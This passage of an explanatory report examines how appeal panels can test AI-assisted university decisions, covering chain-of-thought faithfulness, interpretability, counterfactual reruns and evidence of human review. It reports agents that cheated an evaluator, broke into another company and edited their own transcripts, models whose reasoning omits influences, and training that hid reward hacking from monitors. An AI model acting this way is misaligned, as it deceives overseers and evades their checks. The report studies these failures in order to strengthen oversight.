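Developers occasionally show raw reasoning to outsiders. After the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents cheated an evaluator, staff of METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that they worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. Outside reviewers are unlikely to get similar access for a dispute over three credits.

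### How researchers measure faithfulness

Researchers cannot check a chain of thought against a known list of the model's real reasons, so they plant a reason and see whether it turns up in the text. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, used this procedure:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a particular wrong answer, for instance that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
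3. If the model switches to C, count the hint as having influenced it.
4. Check whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

The faithfulness rate is then

influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint / all influenced answers.

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that when a hint changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint 25 percent of the time. The figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 39 percent. According to Young, the reasoning in that study also tended to be longer when it did not acknowledge the hint, so the length of an explanation did not show that it was complete.

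Those models are now old. Young tested 12 open-weight models on 498 questions with six types of hint. One type only reordered the answer choices and rarely had an effect. The other five changed 10,276 answers, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 percent of them. This rate ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 percent across models, with no clear link to model size.

| Hint | Answers it changed | Share in which the reasoning acknowledged it |
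|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| An expert professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| The question's hidden data contain this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

A college's name is probably more like the professor's opinion than a leaked answer key, since it hints at quality without breaking any rule. If so, the higher rates in the table are too optimistic for the transfer case.

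The rise in scores since 2025 may not mean that the models have improved. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent in Young's test, nearly twice its earlier figure. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, the judging was more generous, and the hosted version of the model may have changed.

The measured rate of acknowledgement depends heavily on how it is judged. Young's main figures come from a model that decided whether the reasoning presented the answer as depending on the hint. A second method first searched for keywords and counted any match as an acknowledgement, which raised the overall rate to 82.6 percent. For the hint giving a professor's opinion, the rate rose from 53.9 percent to 97.3. Apparently the reasoning almost always mentioned the professor, but often didn't treat the professor's view as a reason for the answer. An appeal panel could face the same problem, because reasoning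 that mentions an applicant's community college does not necessarily give the college as a reason for refusing credit.

The lowest figure in the table may be too low. Young asked each question only once without a hint, and models sometimes change their answers between identical runs. Each type of hint appeared in 5,976 runs. If the answer would have changed to the hinted one anyway in 3 percent of them, about 180 of the 650 changes in the first row would be due to chance, with no influence from the hint to acknowledge. Excluding those cases would raise the rate to about 49 percent.

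The most important result for universities is that models often acknowledged the hint in their chain of thought but not in their final answer. In a rougher keyword count, Young found signs of the hint in about 87.5 percent of chains of thought and 28.6 percent of final answers. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93 percent and zero. A refusal letter resembles a final answer, so it may leave out an influence that is plain in the chain of thought.

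### Asking the agent afterwards

A panel could also ask the agent why it refused the credit. An experiment in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (Hao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) suggests the panel should give the reply little weight.

Researchers asked three open-weight models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century, and inserted a sentence into the chain of thought. One version was an instruction to leave out Einstein because he was a human and the model hated humans. Another used a milder reason, that pseudoscientific groups had exploited his name. Across 50 such questions, the expected item appeared in more than 99 percent of answers without an insertion, but in only 8 to 26 percent after the hateful one, depending on the model. This is good evidence that the reasoning text affects the answer.

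Hao and colleagues then asked the models why the item was missing. The hateful reason appeared in only 1 to 18 percent of replies, and the milder one in 14 to 71 percent. Most of the other replies contained respectable reasons unrelated to the insertion, such as covering a variety of scientific fields.

The researchers appear to have asked this question even when Einstein was still on the list, but excluding those runs would raise DeepSeek-R1's rate for the hateful reason only from 5 to about 7 percent. A bigger limitation is that a transfer-credit agent is unlikely to reason about hating humans. The milder insertion is a better comparison, but its results varied too widely to predict how another model would behave.

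With some commercial services, the model may not have access to its earlier reasoning. OpenAI says its system discards the reasoning after each turn of a conversation and keeps the inputs and outputs. An agent that answered the panel's question a month later would be writing a new explanation from the saved documents, much as an outside expert would, rather than recalling how it reached the decision. That explanation might still be a useful analysis of the two syllabuses.

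### A penalty that changed the wording

Training can also make the reasoning look better without improving the behaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for reward hacking accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means getting a good score without properly doing the task.

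Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, words associated with hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, while features that suggested hacking became 26 percent more frequent in the solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. If the features are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, for every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned. Anyone who judged the run only by the wording of the reasoning would have thought that hacking was declining.

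In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, hacking-related words stayed roughly constant, so the penalty is the likely cause of the change. However, both runs were experiments outside normal production, and the run with the penalty was small. Google cites the result as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

A provider of education software could make the same mistake with good intentions. Suppose its agent's reasoning sometimes commented on the reputation of community colleges, and the provider trained the model to avoid such comments. The comments would stop, but reputation might still affect the outcomes, and reviewers would have lost the easiest way to notice. A university should therefore ask whether anyone has trained the model on the content of its reasoning. An instruction not to discuss reputation could have a similar effect without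 any training.

### When the text is reliable enough to help

The reasoning can still be useful. Young cites an argument by Baker and colleagues that a chain of thought can be very informative for monitoring even if it does not reflect everything the model computes. Monitoring only requires that the text contain signs of trouble often enough.

The July incident supports this view. The agents went on to break into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. In a report Henry quotes, OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring of written reasoning, which was not running at the time, "would have caught the initial relevant activity" more than a day before the break-in. Some agents had also looked for ways to edit their transcripts, and METR found small alterations in about 7 percent of those it evaluated.

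Reasoning text tends to be most useful when a task needs many steps. A model can do only a limited amount of work before it produces its next token, so in a long calculation it has to write down intermediate results and use them to produce the answer. If an agent adds up the credits on a transcript with 40 courses, its running total probably shows where any error occurred. Deciding whether the phrase "inferential methods" covers hypothesis testing takes much less work, and the model may settle it before writing any explanation.

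This advantage may be shrinking. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. It also says that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The British government's AI Security Institute also warns in its *Technical primer* (2026) that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops.

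Providers can counter this by dividing the work so that the steps must appear in the record. The invented agent could judge each learning outcome in a separate call and quote the passage it relied on. Ordinary code could then count the outcomes and apply the rule. Anyone could check that six is less than seven without trusting the agent's account of steps 4 and 5. Young describes a more general method by Lyu and colleagues, in which a model translates a problem into computer code and the code produces the answer. This suits arithmetic and fixed rules, but a comparison of two syllabuses is harder to reduce to code. Each of the ten judgements would still be open to doubt, though a statistician could check them one at a time.

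### What it supports in an appeal

A monitor that catches most bad runs is useful to a company that operates thousands of agents. An appeal panel has a single case and needs to know whether it is one that a reader of the agent's stated reasoning would have missed. The panel should therefore treat what the reasoning contains differently from what it leaves out.

Factual statements are the easiest to use, because the panel can check them against the saved documents. Suppose the agent stated that the syllabus omits hypothesis testing. If the syllabus does cover it, the refusal has lost one of its grounds. Otherwise the refusal may be justified, but the panel still doesn't know whether the omission was why the agent counted six.

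A remark that the college has low standards would be much more serious. It would be a strong reason to have a person decide the case afresh and to test whether the college's name affects the decision, even though the university could argue that the model mentioned the college's standards but relied on the syllabus. The gap between Young's two judging methods gives that argument some support.

The absence of such a remark proves little. Suppose the panel thinks there is a 20 percent chance (odds of 0.25) that the name influenced the refusal. Young's overall rate implies that raw reasoning leaves out an influence about 30 percent of the time. Assuming the reasoning never mentions the name as a reason when it had no influence, the lack of a mention multiplies the odds by 0.30, and the chance falls to 7 percent. Final answers left out the hint about 71 percent of the time, so a refusal letter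 not mentioning the name would reduce the chance only to 15 percent. These rates come from multiple-choice questions and might be quite different for transfer credit. A summary falls between the two kinds of text, and its rate is even harder to guess.

An agent's stated reasoning can therefore support an appeal more easily than it can defeat one. A university that defends a refusal with an explanation that shows no fault needs other evidence that the explanation is true, especially where the law requires an account of what the software actually did.

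### Saliency and internal activity

Saliency methods are meant to explain a decision without relying on the model's own account. They score each input word by its influence on the output, for instance by deleting the word and measuring how much the result changes, and usually display the scores as highlighting. A panel might see "probability" and "regression" highlighted in the community college's syllabus.

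Williamson warns in the Ofqual working paper that these methods offer some insight but can produce misleading explanations. For example, a model might count an outcome as covered if the syllabus contains either "correlation" or "regression". If the syllabus contains both, deleting either word alone changes nothing, so each gets a score of zero. The highlighting would then suggest that neither word mattered, although the model needed at least one of them to count the outcome as covered. Highlighting also doesn't show whether the model interpreted a word correctly.

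Other tools examine activations, the long lists of numbers that a model computes as it processes text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method developed at Anthropic that translates these numbers into words. One copy of the model turns an activation into a short description, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the two copies for rebuilding the activation accurately, which encourages descriptions that carry more of its information.

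In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool revealed cases in which the model had internally registered that it was being tested but had not written this down. It can also reveal a user's gender or occupation that the model has inferred from context. That would interest a panel that suspected discrimination, but a model can register a fact without using it in its decision. The tool's training also does not directly reward true descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods, including varying the prompt.

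According to Lindsey, Anthropic now runs monitors based on tools of this kind in production, but the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from Goodfire, which sells tools for examining models, reports a simpler technique in which small classifiers called probes detect an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking. A probe for cheating might detect an agent that falsely claimed to have made a comparison, but it would not help with an honest misreading of a syllabus.

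Access is the larger obstacle for a university. Customers of a hosted model do not receive its activations, so only the developer could run these tools on it. Even METR had to rely mostly on text. Henry searched METR's 91-page report and found no mention of activations or interpretability, and METR could not query the main model involved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released their code and trained versions for popular open models, so a provider that runs one of those models could try the method on a disputed case.

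### Changing one fact

An input-change test needs no access to the inside of the model. It reruns the case with one fact altered, as Collier did at St George's. In the invented case, the student suspects that the agent marked the course down because it came from a little-known community college. The provider could test this as follows:

1. Restore the exact text that the model received when it compared the two courses.
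2. Replace the college's name with that of a well-known university wherever it appears, including in web addresses, course codes and staff email addresses.
3. Keep the recorded syllabus and leave out the search, because a different name would retrieve a different document.
4. Run the original and the altered version 100 times each, in alternation, so that changes in server load affect both equally.
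5. Compare the number of refusals.

One run of each version would not be enough, because at the earlier refusal rate of 83 percent, the two runs would give different answers 28 percent of the time (2 × 0.83 × 0.17) even if the name had no effect.

Suppose the altered version leads to 58 refusals in 100. The 95 percent interval for the difference is roughly

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n),

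where p₁ and p₂ are the two refusal rates and n is the number of runs of each version. With 0.83, 0.58 and 100, the difference is 25 percentage points, and the interval runs from 13 to 37. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation. The table adds two further invented tests for comparison.

| Change to the input | Refusals in 100 runs | Fall in refusals, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
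| None | 83 | – | – |
| Different case number | 81 | 2 | −9 to 13 |
| Name of a well-known university | 58 | 25 | 13 to 37 |
| The 2026 syllabus instead of the 2023 one | 6 | 77 | 68 to 86 |

The case number should have no effect, so changing it tests whether the model reacts to any small edit. Here the change had no clear effect. The name matters, but the old syllabus matters far more. This explains the decision more usefully than anything in the refusal letter. It also shows the student what would have changed the result, which is the kind of explanation the court suggested in the Austrian credit case.

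The panel could then read the reasoning recorded for the 83 original refusals. If none of those refusals gives the college as a reason, the panel has found the kind of omission that Young measured.

Even so, the test cannot show that the name decided this student's refusal. At least 25 of the 83 refusals must have depended on the name, because only 58 runs refused the credit under the other name. At most 42 did, because only 42 runs granted it under the other name. That is between 30 and 51 percent of the refusals. The panel hardly needs to know whether this student's was among them, because a person should reconsider the decision if the college's name changes the result that often while the syllabus stays the same.

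A name might also matter for innocent reasons. The university may have a transfer agreement with one college but not another, or the model may have learned something true about a particular course from its training data. The provider should therefore repeat the test with several well-known and several obscure names. If only one name changes the result, the model may be reacting to something specific to that institution. A consistent gap between the two groups would suggest that reputation is affecting the result. Whether that is allowed depends on the university's regulations.

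Detecting a smaller effect requires more runs. If the altered version had led to 78 refusals instead of 58, the interval would run from −6 to 16 points, and the panel could not tell whether the name had any effect. At the same refusal rates, the panel would need about 480 runs of each version for the interval to exclude zero. At the price assumed earlier, this would still cost less than $100.

The test covers only the facts that somebody thinks to change. A panel would probably not think of the layout of the syllabus or the order of its topics, either of which might affect the count. Students and their lecturers may have better ideas about what to try. Like a replay, the test also requires the original model to still be available. A provider could prepare for the model's retirement by testing every new version of its agent with a standard set of changes to names, dates and document layouts,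 and keeping the results with the version history.

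## Showing what the human decision-maker did

The tests so far have concerned the software, but in the invented transfer case the agent only recommended refusing the credit. The student lost the credit when the credit officer confirmed that recommendation, so the decision pathway includes the officer as well as the agent. If the officer read both syllabuses and reached their own view, the panel can examine that view, and the agent's count of six is a side issue. But if the officer only clicked to confirm, the decision in effect rested on the agent's count. The system records the same entry in both cases, so the panel can't tell from that entry which one happened.

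### When a recommendation counts as the decision

This difference matters legally largely because of the SCHUFA case (C-634/21), which the EU's Court of Justice decided in December 2023. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA outlined its method but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions.

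If the court had accepted this last argument, nobody could have given the applicant an explanation, because SCHUFA would not have counted as making a decision and the lender had never seen the calculation. The court therefore held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, lenders refused almost all consumer loan applications from people with poor scores.

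A university student can at least put every question to one organisation, because the software provider normally works on the university's instructions. But the court's test of influence could still apply to the agent's recommendation. The court set no threshold, and the evidence before it concerned what lenders generally did with scores. A student could likewise cite how the university's officers generally treat recommendations, without having to prove what one officer was thinking during seven seconds at a screen.

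Guidance from the EU's data protection authorities adds that the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision. An officer who may only confirm a refusal or pass it to a supervisor might fail this test even after reading everything. The ruling does not bind British courts, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 sets a similar test: a decision is solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement".

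### How people treat a mark they have already seen

Even a person who looks at the work may not judge it independently. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested this with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with a suggested mark of five out of ten, and was randomly told that the mark came from a colleague or from an AI. The researchers also varied the exercise so that the correct mark was either eight or two. Teachers could work out the correct mark from a list showing which of the five answers were right. The researchers then measured how far each teacher's own mark was from the correct one.

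| Suggested mark of 5 | Correct mark | Average error, mark from a colleague | Average error, mark from an AI | Estimated effect of the AI label (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 8 | 1.38 | 1.58 | 0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too generous | 2 | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

When the suggested mark was too harsh, the remaining error was 22 percent larger if teachers thought the mark came from an AI. This figure adjusts for differences between the teachers, such as age and experience. The unadjusted averages differ by 0.20 points, or about 14 percent.

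The researchers found no significant difference for generous marks. However, the interval is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for harsh marks, so the label may still have had an influence. A combined analysis found that the label mattered more when the mark was harsh. Dickinson notes in Wonkhe that this is the direction that hurts students.

The suggested mark may matter more than who gave it. A teacher who kept the five would have an error of three points. On average, about half of that error or more remained, even when the mark came from a colleague and the list made the right answer obvious. The experiment can't show how much of the error came from anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has already seen, because no group marked the exercise without a suggestion.

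Each of these teachers typed in a mark. A log of the session would show that a qualified person entered a mark for a piece of work by hand, which looks like good evidence of independent judgement.

However, the setting was artificial. No student's result depended on the marks, and the median teacher spent about seven minutes on the whole survey. Examiners might take more care with a real candidate, or less when they have hundreds of scripts to mark in a week. The researchers' explanation is also less secure than their main result, because they attribute most of the effect on harsh marks to teachers' belief in the AI's ability but also report that teachers rated that ability below a colleague's.

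Ofqual's working paper identifies the same risk. Wonkhe quotes its warning that people's "performance at checking may not equal their performance on the original task", and its concern about processes that let the reviewer skip the thinking that marking requires. The paper's alternative is parallel marking, which "avoids anchoring". The examiner and the software mark the same answer separately, and the examiner can't see the software's mark until both have finished. Somebody then compares the two marks. If they differ by more than a set amount, a second examiner can mark the answer without seeing the earlier marks.

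### The marker's own account

When a university has no record of how a marker reached a mark, the marker's own account becomes the main evidence. This happened in the OIA's case CS072506, the MBA student's complaint about dissertation feedback, where the marker's account outweighed a detection tool's result.

The university also argued that the passages the tool had flagged did not differ noticeably in tone or style from the rest of the dissertation. The OIA noted that two people had marked the dissertation, and that an external examiner had confirmed the quality of the assessment in a report.

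The outcome seems right on this evidence, but most of the evidence supports the mark rather than the claim that the marker wrote the feedback. Two people can mark a dissertation properly and one of them can still ask a chatbot to write the comments. The consistent tone proves little, because a marker who used AI for all the feedback would also have produced one. The marker's account was more direct evidence, although a marker accused of using AI has an obvious interest in denying it. Dated notes on the dissertation, or the version history of the feedback document, would have supported that account well.

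The marker in this case only had to remember whether they had used AI. A marker who openly starts from an AI's draft would have to remember how much it influenced them, which is much harder. Some of the Greek teachers probably believed they had ignored the suggested mark.

### Half the proposals rejected before anyone read them

Human judgement can also come too late in the process. In autumn 2026, CRANE, a network of cyber security researchers, offered grants of up to £50,000 with money from UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the UK's national research funder. *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that an AI tool rejected half of the proposals before a person had seen them.

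CRANE (2026) told applicants in its call document that it might use AI tools "in initial assessment". It also promised that reviewers would be accountable for their reviews and that the award panel would make the final ranking decisions. The panel could literally keep that last promise while ranking only the proposals that the tool had not screened out. People had a similar role at St George's, where they interviewed only the applicants that the program had not screened out.

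UKRI's *Use of generative artificial intelligence in application preparation and assessment* bars assessors from using generative AI except to refine the language of their reviews. The policy covers UKRI's own funding opportunities, and CRANE ran this call itself under a UKRI grant, so it is debatable whether the ban applied.

After criticism from academics, CRANE agreed to review all the applications again, according to Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026). Reassessing all of them is better than reassessing only the rejected half, because the new reviewers don't have to know which proposals the tool rejected. CRANE could also count how many of the rejected proposals deserved funding. CRANE's own web page, *Calls and Funding*, lists the call as closed and does not mention a reassessment.

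In such a case, the panel's minutes alone would show people making every decision. A more useful record would list every proposal, with the name of the first person to open it and the time they did so. CRANE promises to keep a record of its decision-making until March 2030, but does not say whether this includes the tool's scores.

A cull of this size can remove many good proposals. In *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Yusuf, 2026), six open-weight models scored 2,267 applications to two UKRI research councils. The best model's ranking had a correlation of only 0.17 with the panel members' average scores, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. If the scores follow a bell curve, a tool this weak that rejected the lower half would remove about 40 percent of the panel's top fifth, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. CRANE's tool may have been better, since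 the models Yusuf tested were small and are no longer recent. Yusuf suggests that such scores might help identify the weakest proposals for quick rejection, but that would usually mean rejecting far fewer than half.

*When AI rejects your grant proposal* describes a funding round at the la Caixa Foundation in Barcelona in which the foundation's algorithms flagged 122 of 714 proposals as unlikely to succeed. Two human reviewers checked the flagged proposals and reinstated 46 of them, or 38 percent, and the foundation rejected the other 76. The reinstatements are good evidence that the reviewers formed their own views, but not that those views were right. That would be easier to judge if the foundation reported how many of the 46 eventually won funding.

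UKRI is being more cautious and plans a trial that compares what AI would have concluded about past applications with the decisions people made. No applicant can lose a grant because of such a trial, but the past decisions are an imperfect standard for comparison.

### Evidence that a person judged the case

The best single record is a mark the person enters before seeing the software's. The system should lock that mark, record when it displayed the software's mark, and save any later change as a separate entry. A reviewer can then see the person's initial judgment and whether and how it changed after they saw the software's mark.

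Even this record can mislead. The examiner might have got the software's mark from a colleague or asked a separate chatbot. A busy examiner might also enter a safe middle mark as a placeholder, then switch to the software's mark as soon as it appears. One switch may be an honest change of mind, but if an examiner's first marks cluster around the same number and the final marks almost always match the software's, the first marks were probably not real judgements.

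Edits to the software's output show that somebody worked on it, but not necessarily on the part that matters. An officer might correct the spelling in the invented refusal letter without questioning the count of six. An officer who checks every outcome and finds the letter accurate has no reason to edit it. Reviewers should therefore look separately at changes to the result, the findings behind it and the wording.

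Written reasons are more informative if they contain something that the recommendation did not. "I agree with the assessment" could be written about any case. "The syllabus covers regression in week nine but not hypothesis testing" suggests that the officer opened the syllabus, if the agent had not already mentioned week nine. The officer could have asked another AI tool to write the sentence, so a panel may still want to ask the officer about it. If the system requires reasons only from officers who reject a recommendation, agreeing becomes the easier choice, so it would be fairer to require a sentence either way.

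The time an officer spends on a case can show a lack of judgement more reliably than it can show that the officer exercised judgement. At 250 words a minute, a person can read about 29 words in seven seconds, which is too few for the recommendation, let alone two syllabuses. Unless the officer had studied the case earlier, the seven seconds are strong evidence against a real review. Twenty minutes would be much weaker evidence that a review took place, because the officer might have left the page open during a phone call. If managers set a minimum time, officers may just wait that long before clicking, without reviewing the case.

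Override rates, the share of recommendations that people change, show how a group of officers behaves. They need a comparison, because a low rate could mean either careless officers or accurate software. Suppose the officers change 2 percent of the agent's recommendations. The university then gives a random sample of the same cases to other officers, who don't see the recommendations, and they disagree with the agent in 20 percent. If the first officers either judged a case independently or just clicked, the share they judged is roughly

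override rate / disagreement rate without the recommendation = 2% / 20% = 10%.

This estimate is rough, because an officer might consider a case carefully and still be persuaded by the agent's analysis, but the university would have to explain a tenfold gap.

Published figures can help show when an override rate is suspiciously low. The University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* (2026) reports that, on more than 750 essays, leading AI systems matched the degree class human markers gave only about half the time. If examiners accepted 98 percent of the classes such a system proposed, it would be hard to believe that they had marked the essays themselves. But human examiners also disagree with each other, so a university should measure that disagreement on its own students' work.

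A high override rate doesn't prove good judgement either. An officer who rejected every fifth recommendation at random would have a high override rate and make the decisions worse. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average, partly because the radiologists gave them too little weight.

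A more direct test is to plant errors, as Goulas and colleagues did. The university could put 60 recommendations it knows are wrong into the officers' normal queue, hold back any resulting letters, and count how many errors the officers catch. If they catch 12, their review offers little protection, however long they spend on it. Such tests show only how the officers perform in general, so a panel hearing one student's appeal must combine them with the record of that case and the officer's answers to the panel's questions.

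### The time that full review takes

One objection is that proper human review would cancel the benefit of the software. Wonkhe quotes Ofqual's working paper as accepting that there is "no efficiency gain" if a person properly reviews every response. Williamson also says it is challenging to build in human review without losing the gains. The objection is strongest for essay marking, where most of the work is reading and judging, and where Ofqual's rules do not allow software to be the sole marker.

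It is weaker for tasks that involve a lot of work besides judgement. Suppose an officer working alone needs 20 minutes for each of the 20,000 transfer requests a year assumed earlier, 12 to find the documents and eight to compare the courses. The agent recommends refusal in 6,000 cases.

| Arrangement | Officers' time per year |
|---|---|
| Officers do everything | 6,667 hours |
| Agent recommends; officers find the documents again and redo every comparison | 6,667 hours |
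| Agent finds the documents; officers compare all the courses without seeing a recommendation | 2,667 hours |
| The same, but only for the 6,000 proposed refusals and 6,000 of the proposed approvals | 1,600 hours |
| Officers click after seven seconds | 39 hours |

The third arrangement cuts the time by 60 percent, and a person still judges every case. The agent no longer supplies an answer for the officer to accept, but it could still influence the officer by finding the wrong syllabus, so its search results should be visible.

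The fourth saves more by leaving 8,000 approvals to the software. Few students would contest an approval, but some may get credit for a course they did not really cover and struggle later, so the university should also check a sample of the results. The officers' queue includes 6,000 approvals because, if it contained only proposed refusals, the officers would know what the agent had recommended before they opened a file.

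Marking has no separate group of refusals to review, because any mark can be too low. An exam body could instead have examiners mark first and use the software to pick out marks that look wrong. Williamson writes that Ofqual is particularly supportive of exploring AI in quality assurance. Using software only to check marks saves less time than automated marking, but the record shows that the examiner's judgement came first.

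Software may also make some decisions better than people do, and requiring human review of those decisions could add errors as well as costs. Outside regulated exams, a university with good evidence of this could openly treat the decision as automated, though in the EU it would then have to meet the conditions in Article 22 of the GDPR. Being open about the automation would be more honest than paying an officer to approve the decision without reviewing it, and a student who appealed would know that no person had yet judged the case.
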